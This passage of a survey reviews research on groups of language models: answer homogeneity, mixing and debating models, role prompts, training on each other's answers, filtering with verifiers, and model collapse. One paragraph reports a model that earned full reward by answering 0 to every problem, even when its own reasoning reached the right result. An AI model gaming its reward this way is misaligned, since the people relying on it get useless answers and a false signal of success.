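Models can also give similar answers to open-ended requests, which have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 such requests and compared them using embeddings. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly produced versions of "time is a river", with a smaller cluster around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

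However, any two answers to the same request will be more alike than answers to different ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas for the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the earlier study's threshold for convergence. The earlier study's same-request pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so a difference remains, but it is smaller than published. The time metaphor was also a favourable example, because time had some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Answers on that topic are concentrated, though, with 80 per cent of those from 15 newer models comparing time to a river. They also found that changing the prompt made answers more varied, so some of the sameness comes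 from how people ask.

### Does a mixture beat its best member?

Early evidence for mixing models was encouraging. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes a system in which six models answer a request, then read all six answers and write new ones. This repeats over several layers, and then one model combines the last set into a final answer. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges answers to everyday requests, while WizardLM 8x22B, a single open model, scored 51.3 per cent. But the system differed from a single model both in using different models and in producing many more answers.

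*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) separates the effect of using different models from the effect of combining several answers. Its method, Self-MoA, samples several answers from the best model alone and has an aggregator combine them. Self-MoA beat mixtures of different models on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the models in the mixture varied in quality.

A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a good model's estimates have an error variance of 1, a weaker model's have a variance of 4, and the two models' errors are independent. The average of one estimate from each has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the good model alone, even though the errors are independent. Two estimates from the good model, with errors correlated at 0.6, average to a variance of 0.8. The mixed pair would do better than two estimates from the good model only if the weaker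 model's variance were below 2.2.

The aggregator could do better by giving the good model's estimate more weight. A weight of 80 per cent would reduce the variance of the mixture to 0.8, but setting the weights requires knowing which model is better. Without that knowledge, mixing is a sensible precaution, because picking one of the two models at random gives an expected squared error of 2.5, twice that of the plain average. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* also identifies situations in which mixing can help. On this calculation, these should be situations where the models are about equally good but make different mistakes, or where the aggregator can tell good answers from bad.

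Less correlated errors don't guarantee a more accurate vote. In a small experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, combining Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the agents' successes by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy on 250 questions rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Naming a role and supplying a procedure

Role names are popular because they are easy to add. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested whether they have any effect. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write programs that learn to make predictions from a table of data, and then ran the programs. Some prompts called the model a data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. Others gave it step-by-step instructions of the kind an expert would follow, or a tool that described the columns of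 the data. The table gives F1 scores for the four classification tasks. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a program finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right, and 100 is perfect. The procedure and tool columns are for prompts without a role name.

| Dataset | Nothing added | Role name | Expert procedure | Data tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
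| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8–35.0 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.0–65.8 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

Role names had almost no effect, and asking the model to write its own plan first didn't help. The procedure raised the score on every dataset, by a large margin on two of them. The tool helped on WiFi, where the model seems to have lacked knowledge of the data, but hurt on EU-IT. Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences mean little. Some large differences also call for caution. With both a role and the procedure, the score on Yelp was a perfect 100, which could mean that the programs predicting customers' star ratings had access to the answers in some form.

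The experiment used single agents, so it doesn't show that a group gains when its members follow different procedures. If one procedure is best for every question, the designer should give it to all the agents. Different procedures are useful when they suit different questions or lead agents to make different mistakes, but the experiment didn't test either case.

In *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested roles in groups of agents. Three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions in turn, each reading the previous agent's full response. The researchers gave all three agents related specialities, either in the subject of the questions or in another field. In three of the four subjects, accuracy was highest when the agents' specialities matched the questions.

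| Subject of the questions | Matching experts | Best mismatched experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| Business | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Health | 30.4 | 28.9 |
| Law | 20.8 | 19.2 |

The gains are about 1.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues emphasise the relative improvement in health and law, which averages 6.75 per cent, but it looks large mainly because the scores are so low. The comparison also lacks a group without roles. Telling an agent to answer a legal question as a doctor might make its answer worse, in which case the right role would only avoid harm. Groups of specialists also scored 1.25 per cent higher, in relative terms, than groups with the roles of solver, critic and coordinator.

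### Information that only the whole group has

Agents with different information can help each other even if they are copies of one model with identical prompts. The clearest case is synergy, where the agents hold information only jointly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with three agents that each see one random bit (0 or 1). The correct answer is the exclusive-or of the three bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even.

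An agent that sees only a 1 knows nothing about the answer, because the other two bits are equally likely to make the total odd or even. If two agents share their bits and find a 1 and a 0, they know that the answer is the opposite of the third bit, but they haven't seen that bit, so even a clever agent can only guess. An agent that receives all three bits can easily work out the answer.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl looked for synergy in groups of models playing a guessing game. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. Suppose the target is 124. If all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120, and if they all guess 13, it is 130. As long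 as they behave identically, they will jump back and forth between totals that are too low and too high, but they can win if six settle on 12 and four on 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told each agent to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

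One of his tests for synergy calculates

*I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁),

where *V*ₜ is the error in the group's total in round *t*, and *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, measured from an equal share of the target. The value is positive if the group's error predicts its next error better than the members' guesses do when one adds up what each predicts separately. Riedl compared it with the values from shuffled data, and the typical group came out above them under all three prompts.

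This evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Only 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the test at the 5 per cent significance level, fewer than expected by chance. In a test for synergy between pairs of agents, 32 per cent of groups passed. Fewer groups passed with the instruction to think about others (18 per cent) than with the plain prompt (37 per cent), but in a stricter analysis only the groups with that instruction showed synergy. The result therefore depends a good deal on how one measures synergy.

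The instruction led agents to keep to more distinct patterns of guessing. The guesses of three agents together also predicted the group's next error, which they did not do under the other prompts. But adding the third agent's guesses barely improved on the prediction from the best pair, so the result was closer to alignment between agents than to the three-bit example.

Success rates for GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly between the prompts. Synergy alone didn't predict success, but groups did better when they combined it with redundancy, meaning information that several agents share. Four other models, tested in 100 groups per prompt, all succeeded more often with personas than without. The success rate rose from 60 to 75 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 11 to 14 per cent for the smallest model. Adding the instruction to think about others did not consistently raise success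 rates further.

Neither the choice of personas in a group nor their variety made a detectable difference. That may explain why role names helped in the guessing game but not in data analysis. In the game, almost any lasting difference between agents can stop them from moving together, while in data analysis a difference helps only if it leads to a better program.

In this game, a group is at a disadvantage compared with a single agent, and Riedl did not set out to show that groups can do better. One agent that chose all ten numbers could find any total from 0 to 500 in at most nine rounds by repeatedly halving the range. Synergy appeared because the rules divided control among agents that couldn't talk to one another.

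### When each agent holds part of the evidence

In the guessing game, agents couldn't exchange what they knew. Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to study groups that can. The facts that every member has favour a wrong choice, but the right one is favoured by facts spread across individual members. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that human groups tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only some members know.

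Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave a version of this task to five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose among four candidates. Each agent saw the same four criteria favouring a decoy, and two of another six criteria that favoured the right candidate. He compared a debate with votes among agents that didn't communicate, and with a placebo debate of irrelevant messages.

| Method | Accuracy (per cent) | Tokens per question |
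|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
| Debate with divided evidence | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate with divided evidence | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Vote among 5 answers with divided evidence | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 answers with divided evidence | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Random guess | 25.0 | – |

The model could do the task, since one agent with all the evidence nearly always succeeded. Most agents favoured the decoy, so voting failed and adding more votes made it worse. Debate did much better than a vote with about the same number of tokens, so the messages seem to have helped, but debate still scored below random guessing.

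One reason is that the agents often left out their private criteria. All five agents mentioned every private criterion they held in only 6 per cent of cases. Even fairly forthcoming agents would rarely do this, because it requires ten separate mentions. If each mention had an independent 62 per cent chance, all ten would occur only about 0.8 per cent of the time. Some criteria were known to more than one agent, so the group could have assembled the full evidence without every mention, but it would still have had to recognise what the evidence implied.

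Agreeing with one another made the agents less likely to drop a wrong answer. About 79 per cent of first answers named the decoy. When an agent and its four peers all favoured it, the agent changed its answer only 4 per cent of the time in the real debate, compared with 63 per cent in the placebo debate. The agents probably scored higher with irrelevant messages because those messages broke up the false consensus and left them choosing almost at random.

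A larger model did no better. DeepSeek-R1 14B answered all 50 questions correctly when it had the full evidence and none when the evidence was divided among agents. Private thinking made up 94 per cent of its text, which left little for the other agents to read. In a different task, agents held parts of a programming problem and could check their code. Debate beat the placebo there by 8.7 percentage points, but with only 80 problems the true difference could be zero.

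Dividing information among agents therefore helps only if the agents disclose what they know, one agent receives all of it, and that agent gives it more weight than the consensus. A designer could make disclosure more reliable by having agents list their evidence before anyone proposes an answer. But where one agent can hold all the evidence, as it could here, giving it everything is more accurate than a debate and uses about one-thirtieth as many tokens.

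## What do models gain from training on each other's answers?

These debates did not change the agents' weights, so the agents carried nothing over to the next question. But if a group reaches better answers than its members do alone, training the members on those answers may let them keep some of the improvement.

### Turning debates into training data

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned copies of a model on records of their own debates. Three agents first answer a problem separately. Each then reads a summary of the other two agents' answers and writes a final answer. The label is the majority vote among the final answers, so the method needs no answer key.

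Each agent consists of two models, a generator that writes the first answer and a critic that writes the final one. The generator trains on its own first answers that match the label. The critic trains on debates in which its final answer matched the label. In a chosen proportion of these, the agent corrected a first answer that didn't match, and in the rest it kept one that did.

Suppose the agents first answer 12, 15 and 12, and all three finish with 12. The first and third generators train on their first answers, while the second gets no training example from this problem. The second critic gets an example of correcting an answer, and the other two get examples of keeping one. Because each model trains only on its own agent's answers, the copies can become different from one another. The six fine-tuned models then debate again to produce data for another round of training.

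Subramaniam and colleagues trained models on 500 problems and tested them on another 500, all from the easiest three of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after one round of training. In the fifth column, a single model trained on the majority answers, and copies of it then debated.

| Model | One answer | Vote among three | Debate, no training | Debate, one model trained | Debate, separate models trained |
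|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 4B | 45.6 | 47.2 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8 | 47.2 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

GPT-3.5 gained 13.8 percentage points in all, but 8.9 of them came from debating, before any training. Comparing the last two columns shows the value of training separate models. For Phi-3, separate training leads by 2 points, but each score has a standard error of about 2.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The lead is more convincing across the whole study, because separate training scored higher for all four models on all three tests, which also included arithmetic and school word problems.

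Subramaniam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 word problems instead of 500, "to construct nonoverlapping confidence bars". Choosing the sample size for that purpose makes the bars less informative. The gap between the bars for the trained group and the untrained debate was a hundredth of a point.

Repeating the procedure gives better evidence. Over five rounds of training, Phi-3's score on MATH rose from 58.8 to 66.0 per cent and Mistral's from 22.5 to 28.2 per cent. Both increases are more than twice their standard errors. When only one model was trained, its score stopped improving after the first round and then fell.

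### Why a single model stalls

Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the stall to a loss of variety in how the agents reason. A model that trains repeatedly on majority answers settles on a narrow range of solutions, so debate among its copies adds less. By several measures, answers from the single trained model became more alike with each round, while those from separately trained models stayed varied.

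Two ways of making the agents differ that take less compute did not work as well. Sampling the single trained model at a temperature of 2 gave more varied answers but lower accuracy than separate training. Llama 3 agents that were each given an identifier and a job description, without any training, scored 50.8 per cent on MATH, slightly less than with ordinary debate. This is consistent with other experiments, in which role names had a small effect.

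A simple mathematical model shows how identical copies might come to specialise. Suppose a copy's skill is, by chance, 0.40 on one topic and 0.30 on each of two others. It trains on the questions it gets right, so each skill grows by a percentage equal to its share of those questions, to 0.40 × 1.40 = 0.56 and 0.30 × 1.30 = 0.39. Because a model has limited capacity, Subramaniam and colleagues rescale the skills to add up to 1, which gives 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. The small initial advantage has grown, and another copy may start with an advantage on a different topic.

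This explains why copies diverge but not why a group of them improves, because the rescaling keeps each copy's average skill at one third. As with imitation of several experts, the group improves only if the specialists make different mistakes or the critics can recognise the right answer.

The critics do seem to be essential. When Subramaniam and colleagues left them out and trained only generators, GPT-3.5 scored 50.8 per cent on MATH and Llama 3 scored 50.5, both lower than in a debate without training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, offer a theoretical reason. They start from the proof by Choi and colleagues that debate need not move agents towards the right answer on average, and then let each agent also weigh the arguments for itself. If *p* is its belief in the right answer, one round changes the expected belief to

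*p* + *δ*/(*S* + *C*),

where *S* is the weight of the evidence the agent already has and *C* is the weight that the round adds. The critical quantity is *δ*, the extra support that the agent's own judgement gives the right answer, beyond what its existing belief would give.

Suppose an agent believes the right answer with probability 0.6 on evidence of weight 10. Each round of debate, its peers add a weight of 2 and its own judgement adds a weight of 1. If 90 per cent of its own judgement favours the right answer, *δ* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and its belief rises by 0.3/13, or 2.3 percentage points, in the first round. If its judgement only repeats what it already believed, *δ* is zero and the debate does not raise its belief on average. The gains shrink to 1.9 and then 1.6 points in the next two rounds even if *δ* stays the same, because the new evidence is a smaller share of the total.

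Liu and colleagues therefore trained models to judge between conflicting arguments. A model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, then reads two of them and answers again. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that match an answer key at both stages. They report better results than ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including the newer Qwen3, both in debate and when the model works alone.

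### What the trained group has and hasn't shown

On MATH, the trained GPT-3.5 group beats both the original model answering once and a single fine-tuned copy answering once, which scored 48.9 per cent. It therefore passes the comparisons with the average and the best member by a wide margin. The equal-compute comparison is less clear. For each problem, the group generates three first answers, three summaries and three final answers. A debate among copies of one trained model uses about the same compute at run time, so the group's lead over that debate supports using separate weights. But a fair test against a single model would take a majority vote over about nine of its answers. The closest baseline, a model fine-tuned on majority answers, scored 53.4 per cent with a vote over only three. Separate training also requires fine-tuning six models instead of one.

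Subramaniam and colleagues did not compare the group with the original model's pass@*k*, so their results don't show that the group can solve problems the original model couldn't solve in many attempts. There is some reason to doubt that it can, because the generators learn only from answers they have already given. Training makes those answers more common but doesn't add answers from any other source.

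It is also unclear what the models learned. Before training on each other's answers, Mistral models solved only 18 per cent of the MATH test problems by debate. If the training problems were equally hard, the majority answer, which served as the label, was wrong on about four in five of them. Wrong answers vary more than right ones, so fewer of them match the label and enter the training data, but many must still have entered it. Mistral improved anyway, perhaps partly because it learned to lay out its solutions more reliably.

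Most of the benefit also depends on the models continuing to debate. When the trained models answered alone, they scored only 0.6 to 4.6 points higher on MATH than the original models.

### A partial replication

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, tested a similar idea on four small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three copies of a model debated for two rounds, and the majority answer again served as the label. In one version, they trained the model to imitate answers that agreed with the majority. They used this version to represent multi-agent fine-tuning, but it lacks that method's separately trained generators and critics, so it more closely resembles the single-model baseline.

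Imitation did little to improve debate accuracy, which rose in seven of 12 combinations of model and test and fell in five, with a median change of 1 percentage point. Direct preference optimisation worked much better, raising accuracy in all 12 combinations, by a median of 8 points. This method uses pairs of answers to the same problem, one that agreed with the majority and one that didn't, and trains the model to make the first more likely relative to the second.

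The table gives the results for Llama 8B, which had some of the largest gains, in per cent.

| Test | Debate: before | After imitation | After preference training | Alone: before | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 32.8 | 34.1 | 59.7 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 81.9 | 57.9 | 42.1 | 77.4 |
| MathQA | 44.6 | 44.1 | 69.3 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 51.2 |

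After preference training, a single Llama 8B did better than three copies debating before the training. This more than passes the equal-compute comparison if only run-time compute is counted. Samanta and colleagues also report that pass@20 on MATH rose by 22.4 percentage points, which would be a gain on the strictest of the four comparisons.

A limit on the length of answers complicates both results. In the main experiments, the models could write only 256 tokens, which is short for a competition problem. More attempts don't help a model whose answers always run out of space, so a model that learns to be brief will score higher on pass@20 without being better at mathematics. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their models learned to finish more often. In debates on word problems, the smallest model's share of unreadable answers fell from 13.8 to 0.6 per cent. But the researchers report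 that the improvements persisted when they removed the limit, and they attribute most of the gains to better reasoning.

For all four models, preference training on debates raised MATH scores by 7 to 17 points, compared with 0 to 4 points for preference training on a single round of votes. This suggests that debates supply better labels than simple votes, but the models trained on debates also saw the other agents' arguments during training, which may have contributed to the gains. For the smallest model, however, reinforcement learning on simple votes worked about as well as debate.

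### Distilling a group into one model

A debate has to be run again for every question. Distillation can avoid this by training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher is a group of models, the developer runs the group during training and only the student afterwards. MAGDi (2024) trained small models this way on records of interactions between agents.

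In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026), Feng, Panaganti and colleagues turned distillation into a cycle. Several different models answer a set of questions together, and each then trains on the group's answers. The improved models form a new group, whose answers become the next training data. The cycle runs up to three times, and the researchers use a separate set of questions to choose which version to keep.

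Feng and colleagues tried several ways of combining the models. A router can send each question to the model most likely to answer it well, or the models can debate. Models that share a vocabulary can also average their next-token probabilities, and models with the same architecture can merge their weights. In the simplest form of distillation, students train only on the group's answers. In another form, the training data comes in equal parts from the group, the best student and the student being trained, partly to stop the students from becoming too similar.

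Across 15 tests, the individual models improved by 8.0 per cent on average and the groups by 14.9 per cent. These averages are hard to interpret because the tests use different scales and most systems started near zero on one test. The table gives results for three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that combined their answers by debate and trained on the mixed data. GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, and TheoremQA contains problems that require applying theorems.

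| Test | Best model alone: before | After | Group: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 81.7 | 84.3 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3 | 32.3 | 22.2 | 36.4 |
| TheoremQA | 32.8 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 32.8 |

The group improved more than the best model did, but it started from lower scores. On MATH, the group's final score was still below the best model's score before any training. On TheoremQA, it only matched the best model's original score. On GPQA Diamond, it overtook the best model, but its final lead was four questions out of 99. The group therefore fails the best-member comparison on two of the three tests, and the evidence that it passes on the third is weak. The best model on its own improved on all three tests, with no extra computation at run time.

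How can a strong model learn from a group that performs worse than it does? In this case, two thirds of the best model's training data was its own answers, because it was also the best student. But that doesn't explain improvement when students see only the group's answers. Three specialised versions of Qwen2.5 7B averaged 61.9 per cent on TableMWP, a test of word problems about tables. Their debate scored 42.5, yet after the cycles of distillation the individual models averaged 72.5. At least in the first cycle, they can't simply have copied a better teacher. They may have benefited from practice on that kind of question, or learned to give complete answers within the 512 tokens allowed. Feng and colleagues report an average advantage of 7.7 per cent over three other ways of using several models, including multi-agent fine-tuning. To find out what the group contributes, one would also need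 to train each model on its own answers alone.

Distillation worked better on MATH. The same three specialised models averaged 77.4 per cent alone and 81.3 in debate. After distillation they averaged 82.0 alone, so one model could do what had taken three. With averaged next-token probabilities, however, the cycle sometimes lowered scores sharply. One group's score on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 73.7 to 27.1 per cent, close to guessing.

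Feng and colleagues also report that the loop helped solve 66.5 per cent of the problems that the initial models and groups had struggled with. This is weak evidence of success on the pass@*k* comparison, because there were only four initial attempts at each problem, one by each of three models and one by the group. On a question with four options, four random guesses include the right answer 68 per cent of the time.

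### Learning from what other models publish

Models can also train on each other's answers without anyone planning it, because people post generated text on the web and developers collect it for later models. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) studies this process when it repeats among several developers, who each have private data and share a public collection. At every update, each model trains on its original data and new text generated by all the models.

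A small example shows how this can spread knowledge. Suppose the true rule is *y* = 2*a* + 3*b*. One developer's data has only examples with *b* = 0, so its model can learn the 2 but not the 3. Another's has only examples with *a* = 0, so its model can learn only the 3. If each developer publishes its model's answers for the kind of examples it was trained on, both models can learn the whole rule without either developer releasing private data. Vu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, repeated exchange can remove errors of this kind from linear models. They compare the result with an ideal estimate based on everyone's real data, which the exchange can approach but not beat.

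They then experimented with two 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. One trained on science questions, the other on school mathematics problems, and both on a collection of books. The table gives their loss (lower is better) after eight updates with different shares of generated text.

| Model and test | Start | No generated text | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
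| Science model on mathematics | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

When half the training data was generated, each model got much better at the other's subject and lost little or nothing in its own. The science model's loss on mathematics answers fell from 1.8 to 1.2, which means that the probability it typically gave the correct token rose from about 17 per cent to 30 per cent, not far below the mathematics model's 37. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because the same number of updates without generated text made both models slightly worse at the other's subject. When all the data was generated, both models got worse at their own subject, a mild form of the degradation known as model collapse.

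Neither model overtook the specialist in the specialist's own subject, but averaged over both subjects, each ended with a lower loss than either had at the start. The exchange therefore passes the best-member comparison on the combined test. This resembles skill selection, in which a model learns each subject from the source that is best at it. The exchange also did better than continued training on the original data with equal compute. This result doesn't show that two models can learn more than one model trained on both datasets, and the linear theory gives no reason to expect that. Vu and colleagues measured loss, not pass@*k*. Their set-up was also favourable, because the models generated text by answering questions from their private datasets, and such text is much more focused than what people post online.

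The drawback is that the models became more alike. For the 1-billion-parameter version, Vu and colleagues compared embeddings of the two models' answers after 15 updates. When half the training data was generated, their similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. Without generated text, similarity fell on both subjects. Some of this convergence is harmless, since two models that learn the right answers will agree more often. But if they also learn each other's mistakes, a vote between them will correct fewer errors, and each will learn less from the other in the next round.

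## How are machine-written answers filtered before training?

To keep mistakes out of the training data, developers usually generate more answers than they need, discard some by a stated rule, and train on the rest.

### What the filters check

The simplest filter compares each answer with a known correct one. In *STaR* (2022), a model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question, a program keeps the texts that end in the right answer, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on them. The improved model then repeats the process until scores stop rising. *EpiCaR* (2026) explains that the model also retries the questions it failed, with the correct answer as a hint.

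*STaR* assumes that reasoning is better if it leads to a right answer. That is plausible on average, but two mistakes can cancel out, and on a question with four options, a quarter of random guesses pass. Other automatic checks have different limitations. A program can pass every test and still fail on untested inputs. A proof checker examines each step of a formal proof, so it catches bad reasoning as well as bad results, but someone must first state the problem in a formal language.

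Many questions have neither an answer key nor a program that can check the answer. For these questions, developers can keep the answers that agree with most other samples or agents, as multi-agent fine-tuning does. They can instead use a reward model to give each answer a numerical score, or ask a language model to judge it. They often remove near-duplicates as well, which keeps the data varied but doesn't make it more accurate.

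### How much a filter improves the data

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 87 per cent of the accepted answers are right. The table shows, in per cent, how the same verifier performs with better and worse models.

| Right before filtering | Accepted | Right among those accepted |
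|---|---|---|
| 90 | 83 | 98 |
| 60 | 62 | 87 |
| 30 | 41 | 66 |
| 10 | 27 | 33 |

When only a tenth of the answers are right, two thirds of those that pass this fairly good verifier are wrong.

Filtering answers before training doesn't always produce a better model. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested several filters for *OpenThoughts*, a project that builds public datasets for training models to reason. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. Each filter selected answers for a training set of 31,600, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The average score across eight tests was 41.6 with randomly selected answers, 40.0 with answers selected by a GPT model acting as judge, and 41.9 with all 63,200 answers. No filter clearly beat using all the answers in mathematics, code or science.

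One possible reason is that the teacher was much stronger than the student, which isn't the case when a model trains on its own answers. Most of the teacher's answers may therefore have been right already, and even a wrong one could demonstrate useful reasoning.

### When agreement is wrong

The verifier in the table accepts right answers at the same rate on every question, but a filter based on agreement does not. Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions a model gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With enough samples, a filter that keeps only the most common answer to each question raises the overall share of right answers from 65 to 76 per cent. But on the 30 hard questions, it keeps every copy of that wrong answer and discards every right one. The verifier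 would raise the share of right answers on those questions from 30 to 66 per cent.

Asking more agents doesn't help if they share the same misconception, and models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Strong agreement also doesn't show that a majority is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each token could identify the hard science problems on which voting helps.

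Repeated training can make the problem worse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving its most likely answer, the probability of that answer approaches 1, whether or not it is right. Models can also learn to give the same answer regardless of the question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model earned rewards for matching the majority of its own answers to science questions, and eventually it answered 0 to unrelated problems. On a question about dissolving sugar, its written reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0 and received full reward because all its samples had done the same.

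Training on majority answers has nevertheless improved models in several experiments, though *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when it works as an open question. The paper examines whether errors in the votes push the model in a common direction across a whole batch of questions, rather than looking at each question alone. If they don't, they may largely cancel out. Another approach adds evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, and proposes giving more weight to answers verified by an external tool.

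### How rare cases disappear

Repeatedly training models on generated text can degrade them even when none of the text is wrong. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

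Sampling is the main reason rare topics disappear when models train on other models' writing. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model trains only on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that the first set never mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and once the disease is missing, no later model can learn about it. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the proportions in its training data, there is about an 84 per cent chance that the disease will have disappeared by the tenth set.

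Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text written by the previous one. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly. Some of the damage may have come from generating text with a search for likely sequences instead of plain sampling. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such search methods over-represent common text even if the model has learned the data perfectly.

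Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally discard old data when they get new data. They pre-trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories and had each generation of models write as many stories as the original dataset contained. Loss on real test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

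A simple linear model shows why. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If data accumulates, the errors of the *i*th generation are diluted among *i* datasets and add only 1/*i*² as much. The tenth model then has 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/100, or about 1.5, times the first model's error, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times. The extra data alone doesn't explain the benefit of accumulation. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues discarded the old stories but generated new datasets as large as the accumulated ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

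However, they count collapse as avoided if the error stays bounded, which allows some permanent loss. In an experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still generated faces that varied in major ways, such as gender, but stopped generating glasses and accessories. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that accumulating data consistently avoids collapse, but it also cites an estimate that generated data must make up much less of the mix than real data. Under the story experiment's procedure, only a tenth of the data would be original after ten generations.

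### How good does the verifier have to be?

Keeping the original data limits the damage from training on machine-written answers, but it doesn't give a model information that the data lacked. Filtering the answers with a verifier can add new information if the verifier has information that the model lacks.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate the verifier must be in a simplified task with two possible labels and unlimited generated data. Let *p* be the share of generated labels that are wrong, *φ* the share of right labels that the verifier accepts, and *ψ* the share of wrong labels that it accepts. A model trained on the accepted labels becomes perfectly accurate if

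*p* < 1/(1 + *ψ*/*φ*),

and gets everything wrong if *p* is above that value. For a verifier that accepts 90 per cent of right labels and 20 per cent of wrong ones, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.2/0.9), or 82 per cent. At that error rate, exactly half of the accepted labels are right. With unlimited data, the model in effect learns whatever most of the accepted labels indicate, so the verifier needs only to leave right labels in the majority. But *φ* and *ψ* are averages, so on real questions a filter can pass this test and still be wrong about a whole class of them, as agreement was on the hard questions.

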